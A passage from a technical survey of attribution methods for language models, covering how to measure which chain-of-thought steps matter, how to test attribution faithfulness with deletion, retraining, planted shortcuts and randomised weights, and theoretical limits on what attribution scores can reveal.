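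CAGE also assumes that a sentence passes on all its sources in fixed proportions. If a sentence takes a number from one part of the prompt and a name from another, and the next sentence uses only the number, CAGE still passes credit back to both parts. Walker and Ewetz therefore present the graph as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

### Three ways to find the important steps

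The three lines about pens form a very short chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its final answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied much longer ones. They took ten maths problems that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves 25% to 75% of the time and generated one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

Their main method resamples the chain. For each sentence, the model writes 100 continuations from the point just before it and 100 from the point just after it. If the sentence matters, the two sets should lead to different final answers. The model often replaces a sentence with another that means the same, however, which hides its effect. They therefore keep only replacements with a clearly different meaning, as judged by the similarity of sentence embeddings. The importance of sentence $S$ is the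 Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer} \mid S \text{ replaced by a different sentence})\;\big\|\;p(\text{answer} \mid S)\,\big]$$

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and 90% of continuations after $S$ end in the correct one. Of the 100 replacements, 60 mean the same as $S$ and also lead to the correct answer 90% of the time, while the other 40 do so 15% of the time. Using all 100, the success rate without $S$ is 60% and the importance is 0.31. Using only the 40 that differ in meaning, the success rate is 15% and the importance is 1.55. The filter makes the estimate less reliable when the model nearly always writes a sentence with the same meaning as $S$. If 98 of the 100 replacements mean the same, only two are left for estimating the distribution of answers, a weakness that later critics of the measure point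 out.

The second method uses attention weights. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention that a sentence receives from all sentences at least four places later. In some heads, which they call receiver heads, this attention is concentrated on a few sentences. These were largely the same sentences across the 16 most concentrated heads, with an average correlation of 0.60, but the correlation for random heads was also 0.45. Switching off receiver heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads, so receiver heads seem to matter for the answer.

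The third method blocks attention to one sentence in all layers and measures how much the next-token distributions change in each later sentence. Because the later text stays as written, the method measures direct effects between pairs of sentences. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, which overlooks a leading zero. In sentence 13 it turns to converting the number to decimal, and it eventually reaches the correct answer of 19. Resampling shows that the success rate rises sharply at sentence 13. Blocking attention shows links between later sentences. The decision to recheck the 20 bits affects the sentence that identifies the discrepancy, which in turn affects a sentence near the end that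 returns to it.

Across the 20 chains, sentences that make a plan or express doubt had more influence on the final answer than sentences that calculate or recall facts. Receiver heads also attended more to sentences that plan or express doubt. For individual sentences, though, the methods agree only weakly. The rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for attention blocking, and the latter rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial, given the noise in resampling and the different effects that the methods measure. They are still too low for receiver heads or attention blocking to replace resampling, which takes more compute.

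### AttriCoT's fitted equations

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, explain the one chain that a user sees, without resampling it. Their method, AttriCoT, fits an equation for every sentence $t$ that the model wrote:

$$\frac{1}{m_t}\log P(\text{sentence } t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{s < t} \beta_{s,t}\, z_s$$

Here $m_t$ is the length of sentence $t$ in tokens, and $z_s$ is 1 if the earlier sentence $s$ is present and 0 if not. Earlier sentences include those in the prompt. The coefficient $\beta_{s,t}$ is the importance of $s$ for $t$. By default, AttriCoT removes one sentence at a time. Without the optional penalty, the fit then has an exact solution, in which $\beta_{s,t}$ is the leave-one-out score. The fit gives more information than leave-one-out scores only when the data include removals of two or more sentences, as in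 a variant called AttriCoT-2x.

Removing a sentence shows its effect on all later sentences at once, so for a prompt of 10 sentences and a chain of 144, AttriCoT needs 154 forward passes plus one for the original text. Drawing 100 continuations at each of the 144 sentences requires generating 14,400 new texts, many of them thousands of tokens long.

Attention blocking is the Thought Anchors method most similar to AttriCoT, since both keep the later text fixed. Blocking measures the change in the whole next-token distribution, whereas AttriCoT measures the change in the probability of the words actually written. AttriCoT's scores can therefore be negative, which means that a sentence made a later one less likely. Wei and colleagues compared the two methods on four reasoning models and five datasets by removing the highest-scoring sentences and recording the drop in log probability. On a set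 of school maths problems, AttriCoT's advantage over the better version of attention blocking ranged from 3% to 19%. AttriCoT also did better in nearly all the other comparisons, though often only slightly on logic puzzles.

This test deletes sentences, as AttriCoT does, so it favours AttriCoT. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling. More surprisingly, when they asked models to rank the steps of their own chains, the rankings scored less than two thirds as well as AttriCoT on the school maths problems, and often less than half as well.

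### Deleting a step and resampling it

The step "3 × 4 = 12" in the pen problem is important in one test and unimportant in two others. If we delete it and everything after it, then ask for an answer immediately, the model may well fail because it no longer has the 12. If we delete only that step, the answer hardly changes, because the next line, "12 − 2 = 10", repeats the number. If we let the model continue freely from the point before the step, it will almost certainly work out 3 × 4 again and reach 10.

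| Intervention | Later text | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the chain and force an answer | Missing | Can the model give the answer at this point? |
| Delete the step, or block attention to it | Stays as written | How much did the later text depend on these words? |
| Resample from before the step | The model writes it anew | Did this step change where the chain was likely to end? |

Deleting a step tests whether the remaining text is sufficient without it, while resampling tests whether the model could easily have continued differently. Filtering out replacements with the same meaning brings resampling closer to a test of necessity, because the model must then continue without the step's idea as well as its wording.

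Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, make this distinction with a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly from any point in the chain. A step that computes part of the expression is logically necessary, yet it does not change the chance of success. They call that change the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$\text{advantage} = P(\text{same final answer} \mid \text{chain including the step}) - P(\text{same final answer} \mid \text{chain before it})$$

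Unlike the divergence that Bogdan and colleagues use, the advantage has a sign. It also ignores shifts among irrelevant wrong answers.

### When does the answer settle?

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut each chain after every sentence, force the model to answer, and record the probability of the answer's most likely first token. They call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary. If the probability is 0.20 before the first sentence and 0.22, 0.25, 0.93 and 0.95 after the first four sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. Such jumps are typical. In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was a median of 4.6 times the second largest.

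The boundary often comes well before the reasoning ends. Depending on the dataset, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it crossed it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after the boundary often contains doubts and checks, but the model's confidence stays high. Scalena and colleagues call this part epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without influencing it.

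They also tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition maths problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and cut off the rest of the text, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary. Changing 50% of the numbers lowered these figures to 27% and 72%.

The comparison supports the boundary, but "epiphenomenal" seems too strong to me. In the last condition, 28% of the answers changed even though the earlier text was intact, so the model still uses the later part to some extent. A check that confirms a correct result doesn't change the confidence, although the same check might have caught an error in another chain. The study also kept only chains in which reasoning clearly improved the answer, so the percentages don't describe easy questions that a model can answer immediately.

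The boundary marks where the model can first give the answer when forced to, which may be long after the decisive step. In the base-16 problem, resampling identifies sentence 13 as the turning point, but forcing an answer right after it gives an accuracy of zero, because the model has only chosen a method and hasn't calculated anything yet.

Availability matters most for saving computation. Scalena and colleagues trained small classifiers on the models' activations to detect the boundary and stop the reasoning there. On one maths dataset, this saved a median of 35% to 55% of the reasoning tokens across three models, and they report little loss of accuracy. For gemma, the classifier stopped too early in 16% of chains and missed the boundary in 25%.

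Du and colleagues report a related result for Qwen3-1.7B. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step rose from 24% to 61% when they switched on the model's thinking mode. They conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins to respond. I think this goes too far, because every resampled continuation still contains a full chain of reasoning. The result shows that the model reliably finds the answer, but it may need to write out the steps to do so.

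### Can one tell from the text which steps matter?

In one geometry solution that Du and colleagues examined, the model writes two similar sentences about a possible error. At the first, its chance of reaching its eventual answer doesn't change. At the second, it questions the coordinates of a particular point and identifies a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) compared text and activations as sources of information about which reasoning steps are important. They count a step as important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. For each chain, they looked for a small set of steps that was still sufficient, removing the lowest-ranked steps first. When gradients were used to rank the steps, the remaining set for gpt-oss-20b on one dataset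 was 23% of the text needed to reach the answer. It was 32% when Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the steps from the text alone, and 26% when the order was random. Gemini's ranking did worse than a random order for all five models on both datasets.

They then trained classifiers to recognise important steps from the activations at each step. The classifiers were right at least 80% of the time, compared with at most 60% for Gemini and 50% for guessing. The activations at a step depend only on the text up to that point, so the classifiers could identify important steps before the model had written the later steps that relied on them.

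The comparison is imperfect, partly because the labels came from the gradient-based search, which already uses the model's internals, although Nikankin and colleagues ran a control with other labels. The classifiers also had training examples, while Gemini had none. Classifiers trained on the text alone scored between Gemini and the classifiers trained on activations. Since a model computes its activations from the text, someone with the text and the weights could work out anything the activations contain about the chain. The activations make this information easier to extract, and a simple classifier can do it, but that doesn't show whether the model uses the information to decide what to write next.

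Du and colleagues measured the importance of each step by resampling 50 continuations, and counted a step as consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote with thinking mode off were consequential. They asked language models to identify these steps from the text, and also trained some models for the task. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about 0.02. Because the measured importance is noisy, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6.

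The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of this ceiling. Training raised the score to between 0.28 and 0.30 for chains that ended in a wrong answer, but only to between 0.065 and 0.10 for those that ended in a correct one. One trained judge started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model that had written the chains, so it could compute similar activations, but it did only about as well as a judge with 27 billion parameters. This suggests that a step's advantage is harder to detect than its removability, even with access to a model's internals. The judges may have done better on wrong answers partly because the consequential step there is often the sentence that states the answer, which is an easy cue.

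## How can an attribution be tested?

Researchers have no list of the tokens behind a language model's prediction, so they have to create their own evidence to check an attribution. They can delete the highlighted tokens and see how the output changes. They can also plant a cue in the training data and see whether the attribution method finds it, or replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes.

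### Deleting the highlighted tokens

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined two deletion scores in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class on the full text, and let $r$ be the highlighted tokens. The scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the highlighted tokens. Comprehensiveness should be high, because the model should become less confident without its reasons. Sufficiency should be low, because the reasons alone should be enough for the same prediction.

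Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that "Superb acting, but the plot is a mess" is a negative review. With invented probabilities, two possible highlights might score as follows:

| Highlight | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a mess" | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| "Superb" | 0.97 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 0.86 |

"A mess" does well on both scores and "Superb" on neither. For methods that rank all the tokens, DeYoung and colleagues highlight the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and average the results. On a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness was 0.212 for LIME, 0.059 for gradients and 0.037 for attention weights, compared with 0.034 for random rankings. LIME probably has an advantage in this test because it also works by deleting words.

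Redundant words are a problem for deletion tests, as they are for leave-one-out. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if a model needs only one of two features, whichever is deleted first appears useless. Deleting more features helps only once the second is deleted too.

### Comparing highlights with human ones

*ERASER* also contains passages that people marked as evidence for the correct label. The annotators marked what they found convincing, without looking at any model, so agreement with them measures plausibility. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, and on film reviews the two measures favored different methods. Attention weights agreed better with the human highlights than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, with random rankings at 0.259), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against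 0.129).

A model can make correct predictions from features that no annotator would mark. Zhou and colleagues describe a cancer classifier trained on X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats many more cancer patients and stamps the time on its images. The classifier may learn to predict cancer from the stamp. A faithful attribution would then highlight the stamp, which no doctor would mark as evidence of cancer.

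### Texts unlike the training data

A sufficiency test that keeps only 5% of a 20-word review leaves one word. The model was probably trained on few such texts, if any, so its output may be weak evidence of how it handles complete reviews.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this problem with a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of single words. A word's importance is the drop in the model's predicted probability when the mask token replaces the word. Every score therefore uses the same baseline, the model's output for the mask token alone, but the model never saw that token while learning the task. Suppose two training runs differ only in their random starting weights. Both models give "good" a 0.9 probability of being positive, but the first gives the mask token 0.5 and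 the second gives it 0.95. The importance of "good" is then 0.4 in the first model and −0.05 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Researchers disagree about what is wrong with such a score. An earlier argument, which Hase and colleagues trace to *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the word clearly caused the change. They object instead that the score misleads readers, who expect it to reflect what the model learned from data, when it partly reflects random starting weights and other choices that were never meant to affect it.

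### Retraining the model

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposes a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from every training and test input, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model is trained on inputs with features removed, the gaps in the test inputs are like those in its training data.

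However, ROAR measures whether a new model can still learn the task from the remaining data, which need not depend on what the original model used. Suppose that "good" and "great" always occur together in positive reviews and that the original model uses only "good". An attribution that highlights "good" is then correct, but if we remove "good" everywhere, the new model learns to use "great", its accuracy stays the same, and the correct attribution fails the test. Zhou and colleagues make this objection, and the ROAR paper acknowledges that the evaluated model differs from the explained one and that another feature may hold the same information.

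ROAR also requires training many models, since the original protocol repeats the training five times for each method and each amount of removal. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, add that ROAR leaks the correct label, presumably because which tokens are removed depends on the label that the attribution explains. For images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

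### Training the model to handle gaps

Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts before explaining its predictions. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens left. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. The test examines the same model that people use, and it works for a single prediction, whereas ROAR evaluates a method over a whole dataset.

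Madsen and colleagues use a similar procedure for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. They leave half of each batch complete and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. On 16 datasets, this did not reduce performance on complete texts. When every token was masked, models with ordinary training did worse than always guessing the most common class.

Their test masks the highest-scoring tokens, recalculates the scores, masks the next ones, and continues until nothing is left. The recalculation matters for redundant words, because the second word becomes important once the first is gone. The result is the average gap, in percentage points, between this curve and the one for random masking. A positive number means that the method found words that matter more than random ones. On short film reviews, the results were:

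| Method | With signs | Without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the best masking order | 56.4 | – |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Gradient (L2 norm) | – | 12.2 |
| Gradient times input | −3.7 | 7.1 |

Leave-one-out loses two thirds of its score when it ignores signs. Unlike an unsigned method, a signed method can mask only the words that support the predicted label, which pushes the model towards the opposite label. The large gap between leave-one-out and the gradient norm therefore comes mostly from signs. Leave-one-out also measures almost the same thing as the test, so we would expect it to do well.

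The search in the first row optimises the test result directly. Hase and colleagues tried several such searches, and with equal computing budgets, only one consistently beat a random search for good highlights. Established methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not consistently beat random search either.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The interventions must also be valid, which for masking means that the model was trained on masked texts. Gradient methods fail by this definition because they measure the effects of tiny changes to embeddings, which differ from the changes people care about. Deletion methods fail when the model wasn't trained on texts with gaps.

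This solution doesn't work for most of today's models, because their users can't retrain them. Madsen and colleagues tested only models that come with a mask token. For instruction-following models, they suggest it may be enough to explain in the prompt that parts of the text are redacted, but they did not test this.

### Soft deletion and retained information

Other tests remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores. These tests are meant to avoid a sharp cut between kept and deleted tokens and to use the scores themselves, not just their order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* found a flaw in two such metrics, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness.

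Both metrics take scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with probability $s_i$ and otherwise replaces it with zeros. It then measures how close the next-token distribution stays to the original:

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{kept}})}{\Delta_0}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{kept}}$ is the distance between the original distribution and the new one, and $\Delta_0$ is that distance when all embeddings are zero. Soft-NC instead removes each token with probability $s_i$, and its score is the resulting distance divided by $\Delta_0$.

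Suppose method A gives four tokens the scores 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16, while method B gives them 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The rankings are identical, but Soft-NS keeps an average of 1 token under A and 1.8 under B. B will usually do better because more of the text survives. The 2026 paper describes the bias in terms of retained text for both metrics, but under its formula, high scores make Soft-NC remove more text, which also tends to raise the result. On both metrics, the method with the higher average score has an advantage unrelated to choosing the right tokens.

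The proposed correction raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For $\pi = 0.25$, A needs $\alpha = 1$ and B needs $\alpha = 2$. Squaring B's scores gives exactly A's, so the two methods now tie, as they should. Repeating the test with different values of $\pi$ shows whether a method concentrates on a few sufficient tokens or covers a broader set.

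On Llama and Mistral models, the paper's method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected comprehensiveness score, but no method dominated on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the inputs remain unnatural because an embedding of zeros corresponds to no token. This may matter less when the same amount of the input is zeroed for every method, although the zeroed tokens can still differ between methods.

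### When the output is a whole text

A generated answer has no single class probability to compare, so *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model answer again from only the selected sentences. A second model then checks whether the new answer still implies the original statement. High sufficiency scores are good in this version, while low scores are good in *ERASER*, so results from the two are not directly comparable.

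Removing the sentences that an attribution selects often has little effect on the model's answer, because the model can answer from what it learned in training. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and the model repeats this fact. It might give the same answer without the sentence. Deletion can then show that the sentence was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it when it was present.

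### Planting a shortcut

If researchers decide what a model learns, they know in advance what an attribution should find. Bastings and colleagues plant shortcuts in text classifiers, using new tokens that occur nowhere in the original data:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1. |
| Token in context | The same rule holds, but only if a third special token is also present. |
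| Ordered pair | #0 before #1 means label 0, and #1 before #0 means label 1. |

The new training set is 20% larger than the original because it includes extra copies of random examples, with the shortcut tokens inserted and the labels set according to the rule. For the two rules with several tokens, single tokens are also inserted into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that the model can't rely on one token alone.

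The next step is to check that the models have learned the rule. On a test set in which every example contains a shortcut, they averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, and their accuracy on the ordinary test sets barely changed. Models trained on the original data got 50% on the shortcut test set, no better than guessing, so no other words in these texts help to predict the labels. The shortcut tokens must therefore be the most important ones in the synthetic texts.

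Two measures compare an attribution with this known answer. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ shortcut tokens that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all of them. If the two tokens of an ordered pair have ranks 1 and 40, precision is 0.5 and the rank for that example is 40. A developer who looks only at the top few words would see just one of the two tokens and could easily misunderstand the rule.

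The next table gives the precision for each type of shortcut, averaged over three datasets. Integrated gradients use the mask token as the baseline for BERT and the zero vector for the LSTM. LIME uses 3,000 altered texts.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
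| BERT, gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM, gradient (L2 norm) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The gradient norm was almost perfect for BERT and gradient times input did poorly, but gradient times input was clearly better for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of the connections that carry vectors past each layer. Both models are small classifiers by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They show that a method's performance on one architecture is little evidence of how it will perform on another, and that success with a single token doesn't guarantee success with a pair.

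The gradient norm came first for BERT here but did much worse than leave-one-out when Madsen and colleagues masked tokens in RoBERTa. A method can locate a planted token without getting the sign of its effect right, but to lower the model's accuracy quickly through masking, it must also identify which tokens support the prediction. Madsen and colleagues raise a related objection to planted shortcuts. They argue that if results depend on the model and the task, those results don't carry over to the model someone wants to explain.

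### Known answers on harder cases

A planted cue is a reliable test only if the model has to use it. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier test with images of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A model could reach high accuracy using either the background or the animal, so an attribution that highlighted the animal was not necessarily wrong. They instead assigned new labels at random and then added a mark to all images of one class, so that only the mark predicted the label. No method consistently placed nearly all of its attribution on the marked area. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the area covered 40% of the image.

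Zhou and colleagues also point out that a model can use the absence of a mark. If a mark at the top of an image means "positive" and one at the bottom means "negative", the model may use only the top edge. It would then classify an image with no mark there as negative, and an attribution that highlights the empty top edge would be correct.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a subtler cue in film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into some positive reviews and another actor's name into some negative ones, then trained GPT-2 on a dataset in which only 0.3% of the reviews contained these names. Replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" actor's in positive test reviews lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. The average drop over both classes was 33 percentage points. When 1% of the training reviews contained the names, the model misclassified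 every test review with a misleading name.

In this test, the name influences the prediction without fully determining it, which is closer to the shortcuts that models pick up from real data. Eshuijs and colleagues also found a few attention heads in the last layers that respond to the names and push the output towards a label. They ran the model on reviews with a neutral name and copied in the activations that the "negative" actor's name had produced along this route. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews. Their new attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution, traces the output of such heads back to input tokens. They report that it detects shortcuts effectively, and that switching off the heads it identifies greatly reduces the effect of the names with little harm to other classifications.

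### Scrambling the model

A faithful explanation should change if the model changes completely. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. In one check, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a second model on randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise its training images. They compared the resulting explanations with those from the original model.

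Plain gradients changed substantially in both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradient values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. Its pictures looked much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Someone judging the explanations by eye might well have preferred these pictures.

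Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Once the top layers were randomised, the signed ranking of the pixels had almost no correlation with the original, but the ranking by absolute value stayed similar and the object was still recognisable. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. A black pixel with value 0 gets a score of 0 whatever the gradient, so the black background of a handwritten digit stays blank even if the model is random. Word embeddings have no such background, but a token with an unusually long embedding vector could tend to get a large score in any model.

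*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of the check depends on the images. It uses pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trains one model to recognise the shape and another the digit. Here, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the check. When a photograph contains only one object, an explanation that stays the same after the model changes may therefore reflect the photograph as much as the method.

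The check can rule out some methods that ignore the model, but passing it doesn't show that a method is accurate. A method that generated new random scores for every model would pass, since its output would always change.

### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

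Disagreement between two methods doesn't show that either is wrong. In the two-word model, Shapley values and leave-one-out give "good" opposite signs because they measure different things. Agreement doesn't prove that two methods are right either, because they may share a weakness. Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had equally low precision for BERT in every test by Bastings and colleagues. As Madsen and colleagues note, comparing two methods can establish faithfulness only if one is already known to be faithful.

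A low correlation between methods is still a useful warning. If a conclusion holds for one method and not another, it depends on how each method defines importance, and the user has to decide which definition fits the question.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Tests with planted shortcuts check the ranking against tokens the researcher already knows. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut hardly needs an attribution, because they can replace an actor's name, for example, and run the model again to see whether it matters. Attribution would be most valuable for shortcuts nobody has thought of, but then a person has to recognise the problem among the highlighted words.

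Spotting a rule from highlighted texts is much harder. A strange token such as #0 stands out, but an actor's name in a film review looks normal. If the rule depends on two tokens appearing in a particular order, even a perfect method highlights both tokens without showing whether their order matters. Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

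*Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case where the user doesn't already know about the spurious correlation. Its title points to a gap in the other tests. High precision at $k$ means that the right tokens are at the top of the list, but a separate test with people is needed to show whether anyone notices them.

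### Which test for which use?

The choice of test depends on what someone wants to do with the attribution:

| Use | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Predict what happens when words are missing | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on a model that saw gaps in training |
| Find out whether a dataset contains other clues to the label | Retraining without the highlighted words |
| Look for a known kind of shortcut | A planted shortcut of the same kind, in the same type of model and with texts of similar length |
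| Exclude methods that ignore the model | Random weights or shuffled labels |
| Help people mark evidence in documents | Agreement with human highlights |
| Search for unknown problems | A trial with users who don't know what the researchers planted |

For a commercial model that users can't retrain, the most informative test is often a small edit to the prompt, such as changing "A report" to "Reports" in the agreement example. Both versions are ordinary English, so the result doesn't depend on how the model handles missing words.

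## What can an attribution score not determine, whatever the method?

A correctly computed attribution score can still fail to answer a reader's question, such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each take a single number $x$ as input. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $2x$ up to $x = 2/3$ and $2 - x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$. Completeness requires the feature scores to sum to the difference between these two outputs. Since there is only one feature, integrated gradients, SHAP and any other complete method give it a score of 1 in both models. But if we raise $x$ slightly above 1, A's output rises and B's falls.

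We can add two more models with the same baseline and input:

| Model | Output | Score | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | 1 | +1 |
| B | $2x$ up to 2/3, then $2 - x$ | 1 | −1 |
| C | $2x$ up to 1/2, then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | $-x$ up to 1/2, then $x - 1$ | 0 | +1 |

C has the same score as A, although small changes to its input have no effect. D has a score of 0, but small changes to its input have the same effect as in A. All four scores correctly give the effect of moving $x$ from 0 to 1, but they can be misleading when used to predict the effect of a different change.

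### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution scores $a(f)$ of a model $f$ and has to choose between two descriptions of how the output responds when feature $j$ moves by at most $\delta$ from its current value $x_j$. We can call the descriptions $g_0$ and $g_1$, for example "rises" and "falls". The user may apply any rule $h$, which turns the scores into a probability of choosing $g_1$. Two numbers measure how good the rule is in the worst case:

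$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \text{ behaves as } g_0} \big[1 - h(a(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \text{ behaves as } g_1} h(a(f))$$

The specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models that behave as $g_0$, and the sensitivity is the same for $g_1$. For any complete and linear attribution method, under two further assumptions, the theorem gives

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

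Someone who ignores the scores and chooses $g_1$ 30% of the time is right 70% of the time for $g_0$ and 30% of the time for $g_1$, a total of 100%. No rule based on the scores can guarantee a higher total. In the example, someone who answers "rises" 90% of the time when the score is 1 will be right 90% of the time for A and 10% of the time for B.

"Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. Completeness then determines that score, as it did for A and B.

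One further assumption is that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline lies outside this neighbourhood, at least some of the time if it is drawn from a dataset. The other is that the class of possible models contains functions that behave as $g_0$ or $g_1$ near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Sufficiently large networks built from ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, can represent such functions.

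The proof constructs a model with any desired local behaviour and any desired score. Suppose we want B's behaviour from $x = 2/3$ onwards, but a score of $\varphi$. The output at $x = 1$ is 1, so the output at the baseline must be $1 - \varphi$. We draw a straight line from that point to B's value of 4/3 at $x = 2/3$, with a slope of $0.5 + 1.5\varphi$. A score of 1 gives model B. A score of −5 gives a model that starts at 6 and drops steeply, but is identical to B near the input.

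This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that real scores mislead half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take $n = 2$, the input $x = 1$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability. The score is then $0.36a - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$, so the two have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. Their general result is "at least a quarter". (Their proof needs a baseline that averages zero, although the proposition doesn't list this condition.)

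They then trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For individual features, they asked whether raising or lowering the value would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the true answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

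### Asking the model directly

Users can answer the same questions if they can run the model on changed inputs. To test whether moving one feature by up to $\delta$ can shift the output by at least $\varepsilon$, they can try $n$ random values in this range and answer "yes" if any of them changes the output. If the feature has no effect, this test is never wrong.

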